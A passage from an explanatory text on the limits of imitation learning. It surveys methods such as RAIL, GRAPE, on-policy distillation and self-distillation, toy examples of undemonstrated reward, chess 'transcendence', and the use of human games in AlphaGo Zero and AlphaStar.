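When the supervisor is a program, engineers can build the agent's limits into the supervisor's training. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this for a supervisor that sees more than the agent, the situation that produces an imitation gap.

The method needs a reward and a simulator that gives both the teacher's and the student's view of each situation. Two *encoders*, networks that turn a view into a list of numbers, learn to produce the same list for both views of one situation and different lists for different situations. Details that only the teacher can see would make the two views' lists differ, so the encoders learn to leave those details out. A single policy then learns by reinforcement learning from the teacher's encoded view. After training, the student runs this policy on its own encoded view,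 so there is no separate copying stage.

The researchers compared RAIL with four earlier methods. Behaviour cloning and DAgger copy a teacher that uses everything it sees. COSIL trains the student by reinforcement learning and encourages it to agree with such a teacher. SITT trains teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for actions that the student finds hard to imitate. Each cell gives the teacher's score, the student's score and the gap between them, as success rates in per cent for the first three tasks and as total reward for QuarterCheetah:

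| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 / 24 / 76 | 100 / 12 / 88 | 100 / 28 / 72 | 2,187 / −268 / 2,455 |
| DAgger | 100 / 38 / 62 | 100 / 15 / 85 | 100 / 84 / 16 | 2,187 / −484 / 2,671 |
| COSIL | 100 / 28 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 8 / 92 | 2,187 / −308 / 2,495 |
| SITT | 93 / 37 / 56 | 95 / 74 / 21 | 93 / 49 / 44 | 963 / 721 / 242 |
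| RAIL | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 99 / 98 / 1 | 2,628 / 2,510 / 117 |
| Student alone, from reward | 100 | 100 | 78 | 1,824 |

SITT narrows the gap in QuarterCheetah partly by making the teacher much worse. On Corners and TunnelVision, two small grid worlds, a student with no teacher did as well as RAIL's student and better than students with the other teachers. RAIL improved on learning alone only in the two tasks with richer observations.

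RAIL's teacher is also slower than an ordinary one, which the success rates don't show because they count any episode that reaches the target in time. In Corners, the agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has 60 steps to reach a target in one of the four corners. An ordinary teacher sees which corner it is and gets there in 4 steps. RAIL's encoder hides the target's location from its teacher. A network trained to predict the target from the teacher's encoded view was right 25.4 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. The teacher therefore has to try the corners in turn, which takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 steps even by the shortest route, or 16 on average.

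Keeping the information out takes care. When the researchers let the reward adjust the encoders as well as the policy, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success rate fell to 28 per cent. Mammadov and colleagues do not guarantee that the student can always reproduce the teacher's policy, and they tested only in simulation. Nobody can retrain a human supervisor's perception in this way, so the nearest equivalent is to have her work from the robot's camera feed.

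### Choosing examples that fit the model

With language models, developers can choose among the supervisors' answers instead of changing the supervisors. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, a method that starts with a set of questions, each with several answers from different models. For each question, GRAPE computes how probable each answer is under the model to be trained and keeps the most probable one. The model then undergoes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers.

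One test used coding, mathematics and logic questions, with answers filtered for correctness. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7 on coding and mathematics benchmarks after training on the answers GRAPE selected, compared with 42.9 after training on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 39.4 after training on three times as many randomly selected answers. For three other models, GRAPE's lead over the strongest model's answers was 3 to 5 points. In a second test, with about 350,000 questions from public training sets, GRAPE's selections beat random selections from the same pool by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. This smaller gain is better evidence for fit because the questions and the number of answers stayed the same.

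Fit may matter because correct answers can differ in style. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all right answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may always prefer one of them. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple linear classifier that copying such preferences can alone make the learner fail at an earlier task, even though the teacher is never wrong. The proof assumes, among other things, that the teacher's preference is stronger for one kind of answer than for the other. A learner that started without a preference and received a reward for any correct wording kept its accuracy. The size of the effect in a full language model is still unknown.

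GRAPE rejects answers that are unfamiliar to the model, including any that use a better method than the model's own. Taken to its limit, this selection leaves the model little to learn. When Zhang, Dai and Peng trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from an already trained version of the same model, it averaged 29.4, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original answers. They attribute the lower score to a lack of variety in the answers.

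The same problem arises with single tokens. Some methods weight each demonstrated token by the probability $p$ that the model already gives it. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that the training signal then fades as $p$ approaches zero, whether the token is the writer's slip or exactly the knowledge that the model lacks. They train the model towards the probabilities

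$$Q=p\,\delta_y+(1-p)\,\tilde\pi,$$

where $\delta_y$ puts everything on the demonstrated token $y$, and $\tilde\pi$ blends the model's own probabilities with those of a teacher model. If the demonstrated token is implausible to the model, the teacher's probabilities supply most of the correction. This did better than the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and dataset that they tried, but it needs a second model that knows the answer.

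### Scoring what the student writes

On-policy distillation, the method in Ma's experiments, starts from text that the student can certainly produce, because the student writes it. The inputs are a set of prompts and a teacher model whose token probabilities the developers can read. If the student writes the token $y$ after the text $s$, that token gets the score

$$A=\ln\frac{\pi_T(y\mid s)}{\pi_S(y\mid s)},$$

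where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. A positive score makes the token more likely and a negative one less likely. As in DAgger, the supervision covers situations that the agent itself reaches, but in this version the teacher only rates the student's action and doesn't supply a better one.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares ways of training a model to ways of learning chess. Copying a teacher's solutions is like watching a grandmaster, whose strong moves occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. Learning from reward is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move the novice makes.

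In one of its examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from what came before.

An 8-billion-parameter student that had already been trained on 400,000 prompts with written solutions scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70 per cent. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reaching 70 per cent with more written solutions would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, if the earlier trend continued. It also cites the Qwen3 team's finding that on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per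 cent in 17,920.

The student may still fail to learn the teacher's best strategy. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem by a clever substitution 90 per cent of the time and by slow enumeration otherwise, and the student can only enumerate. The KL divergence from student to teacher is then $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, and the student still enumerates after training. This is reasonable because enumeration works. But if the teacher never enumerated, the divergence would be infinite, and the student would be in the same position as the block-stacking robot.

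Sometimes the student could use the better strategy but almost never tries it. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, analyse one update with a small learning rate $\eta$. For a sampled token to which the student gives probability $p$, the change in probability lies between

$$\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2\quad\text{and}\quad 2\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2.$$

Suppose the teacher would choose each of two tokens with probability 0.9. If the student gives the first a probability of 0.001, that token's score is 6.8, but the lower bound on its change is only $0.007\eta$. If the student gives the second a probability of 0.5, that token's score is 0.59 and the lower bound is $0.07\eta$, ten times as large. The student also samples the second token 500 times as often.

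In one case, the student and teacher models ended their answers with different markers. Training heavily penalised the student's marker but did not teach the student to use the teacher's. The student then wrote long, repetitive text, although its probabilities at each token still overlapped closely with the teacher's. Zhang, Liao and colleagues call this overlap "spurious agreement". A penalty at one position also affects others because all positions share the same weights. In a sample of 200 positions, the student's end marker accounted for 32 per cent of these side effects.

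They recommend supervised fine-tuning first, so that the student at least sometimes produces outputs to which the teacher gives high probability. They also switch to the KL divergence from teacher to student wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's most likely tokens. This divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so those tokens get a strong signal even if the student rarely produces them. The switch raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming.

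Ma's programming experiments showed that a stronger teacher does not solve the problem. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares four teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and finds that the most capable was the least effective. The paper's explanation is that a teacher helps only if its scores separate the student's correct attempts from the incorrect ones. Scores may no longer do this when the attempts are very different from anything the teacher would write. In a simple navigation task in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), the teacher's guidance was reliable near its own path and became noisier farther away.

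### A demonstration as part of the prompt

A model can also act as its own teacher if the teacher copy gets extra information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions that each have one demonstrated answer. The teacher copy gets the question, the demonstration, and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student copy gets only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, as in on-policy distillation. Kaplan and colleagues also call their method for limiting forgetting self-distillation, but it uses an earlier copy of the model that gets no extra information.

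The teacher is meant to translate the demonstration into behaviour that the model can manage. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent with the demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contains the answer, so this improvement is less informative than how close the teacher stayed to the original model. The teacher's KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations in the usual way.

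Self-distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was clearest when the demonstrations left out the reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2 per cent on medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers lowered its score to 23.5 per cent and cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation on the same answers raised the score to 43.7 per cent, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. In another test, models learned about natural disasters that happened after their original training. Models trained with self-distillation answered 89 per cent of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that drew on the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98 and 80 per cent.

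Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Its success depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did better by 4 and 7 points.

The teacher also has information that the student lacks, which can cause an imitation gap. For example, students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of training, which they call a heuristic fix. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher more direct help, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

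Shenfeld and colleagues found self-distillation difficult when the demonstrations called for a very different way of working, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning first. The teacher is easy to copy because it is close to the original model, but that closeness probably also limits how much new behaviour it can pass on.

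## Why copying does not find reward that was never demonstrated

If a supervisor washes cups one at a time, even a robot that copies her exactly will do the same and never fill the sink to soak a dozen. The recordings don't show soaking, so training on them produces the same robot whether soaking a dozen cups would triple the reward or break them all.

### Three routes

A driver goes to work every day by route A, which earns a reward of 1. Of the two other routes, B and C, one earns 2 and the other earns 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Recordings of the driver show only route A, so they are identical whether B or C earns 2.

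A learner that has only these recordings takes the three routes with some probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, which cannot depend on which route is good. It earns $p_A+2p_B$ on average if B is the good route and $p_A+2p_C$ if C is. Its expected reward is therefore

$$\tfrac12(p_A+2p_B)+\tfrac12(p_A+2p_C)=p_A+p_B+p_C=1.$$

Every such learner averages exactly 1, whether it copies the driver, always takes B or picks at random. A larger network or a better algorithm doesn't change this, because any calculation on the recordings gives the same result in both cases.

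Suppose the learner can instead drive the routes and observe their rewards. It tries B on the first day and gets 2 or 0, an average of 1, which is the same expected reward as copying. After that it knows the good route and gets 2 every day. Over ten days it collects 19 on average, while the copier collects 10. Practice without observing the reward would not have this effect, since an adversarial imitator would learn to avoid B because the driver never took it.

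In the example, trying B and C loses nothing on average, because their average reward equals A's. In most tasks, though, an untried action is more likely to be bad than good. Suppose there are 100 other routes, one with a reward of 2 and the rest with none. A learner that never sees the results would average 0.02 by picking among these at random, so it should copy the driver instead. A learner that tries them in turn needs about 50 days to find the good one, and on average its total reward catches up with the copier's on day 99. Copying is better for anyone who will make the trip only a few dozen times.

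### Adding rewards to old recordings

Recording the reward next to each action may not be enough to find reward that was never demonstrated. Offline reinforcement learning learns from such recordings. The 2020 tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* defines the task as learning the best possible policy from a fixed set of recorded steps and their rewards, without any new trials.

For the driver, the labels show that A gives a reward of 1 but include no information about B or C. They would help if she had occasionally taken B and received 2. A copier would then take B as rarely as she did, while an offline learner could take it every day. Labels can therefore raise an agent's reward from the supervisor's own average, $J(\pi^\star)$, towards $J_{\text{dem}}$, the best that demonstrated actions can achieve, but they provide no evidence about anything beyond that.

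Steier (2026) surveys what theorists can prove about such learners in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, and measures the problem with a *concentrability coefficient*, which is roughly how many times more often a target policy does something than the recordings show it. If the driver takes B on one day in 100, the coefficient for always taking B is 100, and the learner needs correspondingly more data. If she never takes B, the coefficient is infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) likewise warns that an offline learner cannot be expected to do well if its data miss the situations with high rewards.

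An algorithm can still produce an estimate for a route nobody has driven. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the central danger of the offline approach. The estimate is a guess, and an algorithm that picks the highest of many guesses will tend to pick one that is too high. A common remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimate for any action that the recordings barely cover. In the example, a pessimistic learner takes route A, as the copier does.

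Reward labels may also matter less than they seem to in published tests. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced every reward in a range of standard offline datasets with zero or another constant. On many of these datasets, agents did about as well as with the true rewards, or better. Their performance apparently came mainly from the quality of the recorded behaviour, so high scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence that an agent has learned to use rewards.

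### What can tell the routes apart

Knowledge from outside the recordings can break the tie between B and C. If a map makes it 80 per cent likely that B is the good route, a learner that always takes B earns 1.6 on average without any trials. If the map is misleading and the true chance is 20 per cent, the same learner earns 0.4. Vuorio and colleagues similarly gave their agent outside knowledge, in the form of a prior belief that listening for the tiger is worthwhile.

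Other tasks can supply such knowledge if they share some structure with this one. Suppose the learner also has recordings from 50 other towns, where drivers tried every road and settled on the one beside the river. If this town is like the others and B runs beside the river, B is the better guess.

Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, use shared structure to produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. For example, a four-legged robot trained on demonstrations of running at 1 and 3 metres per second should learn to run at 2 or 4. Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery, extends adversarial imitation. The policy receives an extra input, a *latent code*, which stands for whatever varies between the demonstrations. Training rewards the policy when a second network can predict the code from the policy's behaviour, so different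 codes produce different behaviour.

By itself, this reward can encourage useless variety. In a simple maze, every demonstration starts and finishes the same way but crosses the middle at a different height. With an earlier method, the agent's new paths bunched together or strayed from the demonstrations without a pattern. Guided Strategy Discovery encourages variety only where the demonstrations suggest it matters to the task, including where experts take different paths. Its agent crossed the middle at new heights and finished closer to the goal. Across three simulated tasks, its behaviour missed the intended variation by an average of 21 per cent less than that of four earlier methods.

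The agent practises in its environment but never sees the task's reward. It can learn to run at 4 metres per second, but nothing in its training favours 4 over 2. If faster running is worth more, someone who knows this has to choose the code for a higher speed. The method also relies on the pattern in the demonstrations continuing beyond them, and a robot that is steady at 3 metres per second might fall at 4.

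Feedback requires the fewest assumptions. A single trial of B, or one remark from a neighbour who has driven it, is enough. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* used preferences between recorded pieces of behaviour to learn a reward. Agents trained on that reward learned tasks that the recordings did not explicitly demonstrate. The method requires recordings varied enough for the preferences to matter.

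Feedback can also come after the trials. Steier describes *reward-free exploration*, in which an agent explores widely before anyone has defined a reward and can then plan well for whatever reward they choose. A learner that had driven all three routes and recorded what lay along them could pick the best one once someone explained how to judge them. The driver's recordings cover only one route, so the learner could not use them to compare all three.

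### Copies that beat their source

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether human performance is a ceiling for systems that imitate people. The answer depends on how exact the imitation is. A perfect copy earns the same reward as the supervisor because it produces the same runs with the same probabilities. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this equality for cases where no hidden factor influences both the supervisor's action and the result. In one of its driving examples where such a factor is present, the cloned policy earns only half the supervisor's reward.

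An imperfect copy can earn more than an exact one. Suppose the driver takes route A on nine days out of ten and oversleeps on the tenth, earning nothing that day and averaging 0.9. An agent that drops this rare mistake and takes A every day copies her less faithfully but earns 1, without finding any reward she hadn't demonstrated. Random departures from her behaviour wouldn't have helped, because an agent that strays to B or C by accident earns at most 1 on average, and far less if there are 100 bad routes.

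This can be done without knowing the reward, by lowering the *temperature* at which the agent picks its actions. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, the agent picks it with a probability proportional to

$$\pi(a\mid x)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. Suppose a good chess move has a probability of 40 per cent and two blunders have 30 per cent each. At $\tau=0.1$ the agent plays the good move about 90 per cent of the time, and at $\tau=0.001$ practically always.

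In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how much this can achieve by training networks to predict the next character in written records of games from the chess site Lichess. The records gave the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained separate networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, then measured each network's rating by having it play the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

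The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but they did not exceed their caps when they played with the probabilities they had learned. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary to outperform the best expert when every position is equally likely to come from each of the experts. An exact copy then averages the experts' move probabilities, so its reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. A low temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. If 40 per cent of players find the right move and the others make different mistakes, the network plays the right move. But if 60 per cent make the same mistake, the network makes it every time.

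The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In games that the network with a cap of 1000 played against the weakest Stockfish, the lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The network chose Stockfish's preferred move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at an important moment, and blunder in different ways.

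Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network with a cap of 1500 failed because its players' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors do not account for the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Variety did fall as the cap rose, but the researchers could measure it only in positions that many games share, mainly openings and endgames. Three caps are also too few to show whether the explanation is right.

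Averaging out mistakes doesn't find undemonstrated reward, because it only selects among moves that the players already make. Zhang and colleagues say that it is not evidence of an ability to find solutions that human experts couldn't. It can even discard the best of what people demonstrate, because it removes rare good choices as well as rare mistakes. If one driver in 50 takes route B, with a reward of 2, and the rest take route A, with a reward of 1, an exact copy of the whole group gets an average reward of 1.02, while a copy at a low temperature always takes A and gets 1.

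### Combining what several experts know

People also know different things. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 10 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of both. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that copies them exactly also scores 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of the training answers on each subject come from its specialist, the model scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$, or 82 per cent.

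Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection*. They show that, with two experts $a$ and $b$, an exact copy can beat both only if

$$\mathbb E_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the reward that $a$ earns on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the training answers to $x$ that $a$ wrote. In other words, people must write more about what they know better. In the example, the expression is 0.64 when specialists stick mainly to their subjects and zero when they don't.

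A model that exactly copies the answers of a group that includes a lawyer and a doctor scores the same as the group. The group scores higher than any one member because the lawyer, for example, mostly leaves medical questions to the doctor. The model still finds no undemonstrated reward, since someone in the group gave each correct answer.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts and a network of invented facts, which the language model could not know beforehand. Some experts knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, a small model, GPT-2, answered almost everything correctly. They also confirmed that independent mistakes average out. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model reached over 80 per cent accuracy at temperature zero.

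The researchers then tested whether a model could answer questions that no single expert could. Suppose one expert has written that Orla was born in Tarn, and another that Tarn is in Velia. Neither knows which country Orla was born in, but a model trained on both could combine the two facts. The researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on such facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert did know. On combinations that no expert knew, the model was right 34 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the basic facts more raised this to 37 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, such as the town in this example, it was right over 60 per cent of the time.

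These answers count as undemonstrated reward because no expert could have given them, but they are consistent with the argument about the three routes. The recordings would have been the same whichever route was good, whereas the training text would have been different if Tarn were in another country. The text already determined the answer, and the model only had to put the pieces together. If nobody had recorded where Tarn was, the model could not have worked out the country.

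The model's advantage also depended on how it combined the facts. Writing down the town splits one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, each of which some expert can answer. Without that step, the model had to connect the facts internally and mostly failed, even though it had learned nearly all the individual facts. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which they leave to others.

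### Joining parts of different demonstrations

Actions, like facts, can be combined. Suppose two drivers cross the same bridge on the way to work. Anna takes the fast road before the bridge and the slow one after it, and Ben does the opposite. Each fast road gives a reward of 1 and each slow road gives 0, so each driver earns 1 per trip. A trip that uses both fast roads would earn 2.

A copier that sees only its current location takes each fast road half the time. A quarter of its trips use both fast roads and another quarter use neither, so it still averages one fast road per trip. A copier that remembers the first half of its trip can tell which driver it is following and repeats that driver's whole trip, so it also averages one. An offline learner with a reward label for each road can choose the fast road both times.

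Whether the extra reward counts as undemonstrated depends on what makes two situations the same. If only location matters, somebody demonstrated each choice at each place, and combining those choices stays within $J_{\text{dem}}$. If the situation includes everything that came before, as it does for a language model, nobody who took the fast road before the bridge also demonstrated taking the fast road after it. The copier that sees only its location sometimes makes the better trip by chance, but its training doesn't make it more likely to repeat that trip.

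Learning to join parts can be hard even when the parts are in the data. Abreu and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, were given separate segments of paths but failed to infer that the segments formed a longer path. Some designers instead let the agent improve on the demonstrations by trial and error. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach, partly because imperfect demonstrations are cheaper and developers often assume without checking that a supervisor is the best possible.

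### Is human data a ceiling?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI needs to learn mainly from its own experience. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but say that "in isolation" it probably cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas. One reason is that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. The more basic reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in existing data.

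An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the actions of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and seeing what happened. An agent with only the old texts would have had no experimental results to use to correct its reasoning.

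Silver and Sutton use the word "ceiling" for a slightly different limit from the one on copying. It applies to reinforcement learning in which people judge an agent's actions without seeing the consequences. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them may mark down an unusual one that would have tasted wonderful. An agent that learns from these ratings will drop the recipe, however much it practises. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which measure what actually happens, such as whether the people who eat the cake like it.

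In the example of the three routes, a judge who had never driven B or C might score both 0. A learner could then try every route and still go back to A. So trial and error alone doesn't remove the limit if the judge doesn't have the missing information.

Silver and Sutton go further and say that agents trained on people's data and judgements cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. This is too strong if it means the knowledge of any one person, because the model in Abreu and colleagues' experiment answered questions that no expert could. It is more convincing as a claim about what can be learned from human data. A model can draw conclusions from what different people have recorded, but it cannot learn the outcome of an experiment nobody has run unless existing knowledge already implies it.

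A system can search for new mathematical theorems without observing the world, because the axioms already determine whether a proof is valid. It would need observation to learn whether B or C is the good route. Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is a mathematical search by AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test its results.

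### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

In the recorded talk *AI Creativity and Discovery* (2026), Sutton describes discovery as trying many things and keeping what works. It has three steps: *variation* produces different possibilities, *evaluation* measures how good they are, and *selective retention* keeps the best. Evolution, the scientific method, and reinforcement learning all work this way. Supervised learning, in Sutton's view, lacks evaluation and selective retention. A language model varies its output because it picks tokens partly at random, but it has no way to evaluate the novel results, so they are lost.

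Sutton makes a stronger claim about *generative AI*, meaning models that learn to produce text, images or video like their examples. Sutton says their output is either novel because it is random or good because it comes from the data, but never both.

A commenter on Hacker News replied that models learn reusable pieces, such as styles and procedures, and can combine them in ways that appear nowhere in the training data. The answer about Orla's country is a small example of a new and correct combination. It shows that "never" is too strong, but the model still needs a way to recognise which new combinations are good. The clone that sometimes took both fast roads had produced a good new combination, but it did not produce it more often as a result.

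Imitation may also teach a model to evaluate its own work to some extent, because people often check theirs in writing. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel notes that a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again. Such checks can help when the text contains enough information to spot a mistake, but they cannot reveal which route gives a reward of 2. The model also loses the lesson after the answer ends unless it is stored or used in further training.

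Sutton credits several AI systems with results that are both novel and good, among them AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code, and he does not claim that systems containing language models can never discover anything. He acknowledges that developers have extended some language models beyond supervised learning, and says that the limit applies only "to the extent" that a model is still generative AI. A person who asks a model for many pictures and picks the best also supplies the evaluation, so the person and the model together can discover a good picture.

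The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) concludes that Sutton is right about a bare pretrained model but goes too far about systems built on one. In such a system, a language model can supply the variation while a compiler or a proof checker evaluates the results. Sutton's own examples support this reading. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* notes that it is still unclear how far such systems can go beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

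Sutton and Patel disagree more about whether imitation is a good place to start. Patel argues that imitation gives a model a reasonable first approach to problems, so that it gets some answers right and can build on those by trial and error. Sutton replies that knowledge has to be about something, and that a system without a goal has no right answer to have knowledge about. But Sutton accepts that people can supply useful prior knowledge once there is a reward to test it against.

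Patel has the better practical argument. Even if a model had no goal when it learned its habits, they can be useful hints about a goal that developers add later. In the town with 100 other routes, a learner that searches at random needs about 50 trials to find the good one. If it has learned from copying drivers elsewhere which five routes look promising, and the good one is among them, it needs three on average. Similarly, a language model that has copied people's solutions might solve a hard problem once in 100 attempts. That gives trial and error a success to reinforce, whereas a model that began with random tokens might never produce one.

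## Imitation and trial and error compared in games, robots and language models

Copying other drivers can narrow the search for the best route but doesn't complete it. AI systems differ greatly in how much they need human examples to start from. One program learned to play Go better than any person without seeing a human game, while a program for the video game *StarCraft II* made little progress without human games to learn from.

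### Go

For the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, DeepMind trained a network to imitate human experts by predicting their moves, then refined it by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it was given only the rules, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

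For each position, its network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every move $a$ and a prediction $v$ of the result. Before each move, the program looks ahead through 1,600 simulated lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search usually yields better move probabilities, $q_a$, than the network's own. After the game, training adjusts the network to lower

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a q_a\log p_a,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss. (The full formula also penalises large weights.)

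The second term is the log loss of behaviour cloning, with the search as the supervisor. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by copying, but its supervisor improves along with it. A better network makes the search stronger, and the results of the games correct the network's wrong predictions. A fixed collection of human games doesn't get stronger as the network improves, and it can't correct the network's wrong predictions with the results of new games.

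To compare the two kinds of data, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from an online Go server. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in professional games, and the self-taught one 49.0 per cent. But predicting people's moves well includes predicting their mistakes, and the self-taught player became the stronger of the two within its first 24 hours of training.

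The human-trained network had copied amateurs, so this test doesn't show how well a copy of the best professionals would play. AlphaGo Master is a more demanding comparison. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, using the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but with human games and hand-designed inputs added. A larger AlphaGo Zero, which used neither addition, beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. We can't tell how much of that margin came from leaving out each one.

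AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board. It later preferred variations that were previously unknown, a clear case of finding reward that had not been demonstrated. Beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

Much of the final program's strength came from search, which looks ahead at possible moves. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Go suits search because the program can compute the exact position that each move would produce before playing it.

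### StarCraft II

In *StarCraft II*, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see only part of the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at up to $10^{26}$. A player takes thousands of actions before learning who has won. DeepMind says that a system without some prior knowledge would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies.

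Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain the difficulty with an example. Suppose an agent already fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will use them clumsily and lose more often, so trial and error leads it back to ground units. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would need to build them and use them well in the same game, which is very unlikely to happen through random variation.

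AlphaStar therefore began by copying recorded human games. The copy, playing anonymously on the official game server, ranked above 84 per cent of human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning against a changing group of other agents, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent. Both versions played 30 games with each of the game's three races (the sides a player can choose), but the final version started from the rating an intermediate version had reached after 60 games with each.

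Imitation continued during reinforcement learning. Training penalised the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the original imitation-trained copy, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a particular human game. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much these steps helped in a smaller experiment with one map, one pairing of races and less training. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores zero.

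| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitator's behaviour | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

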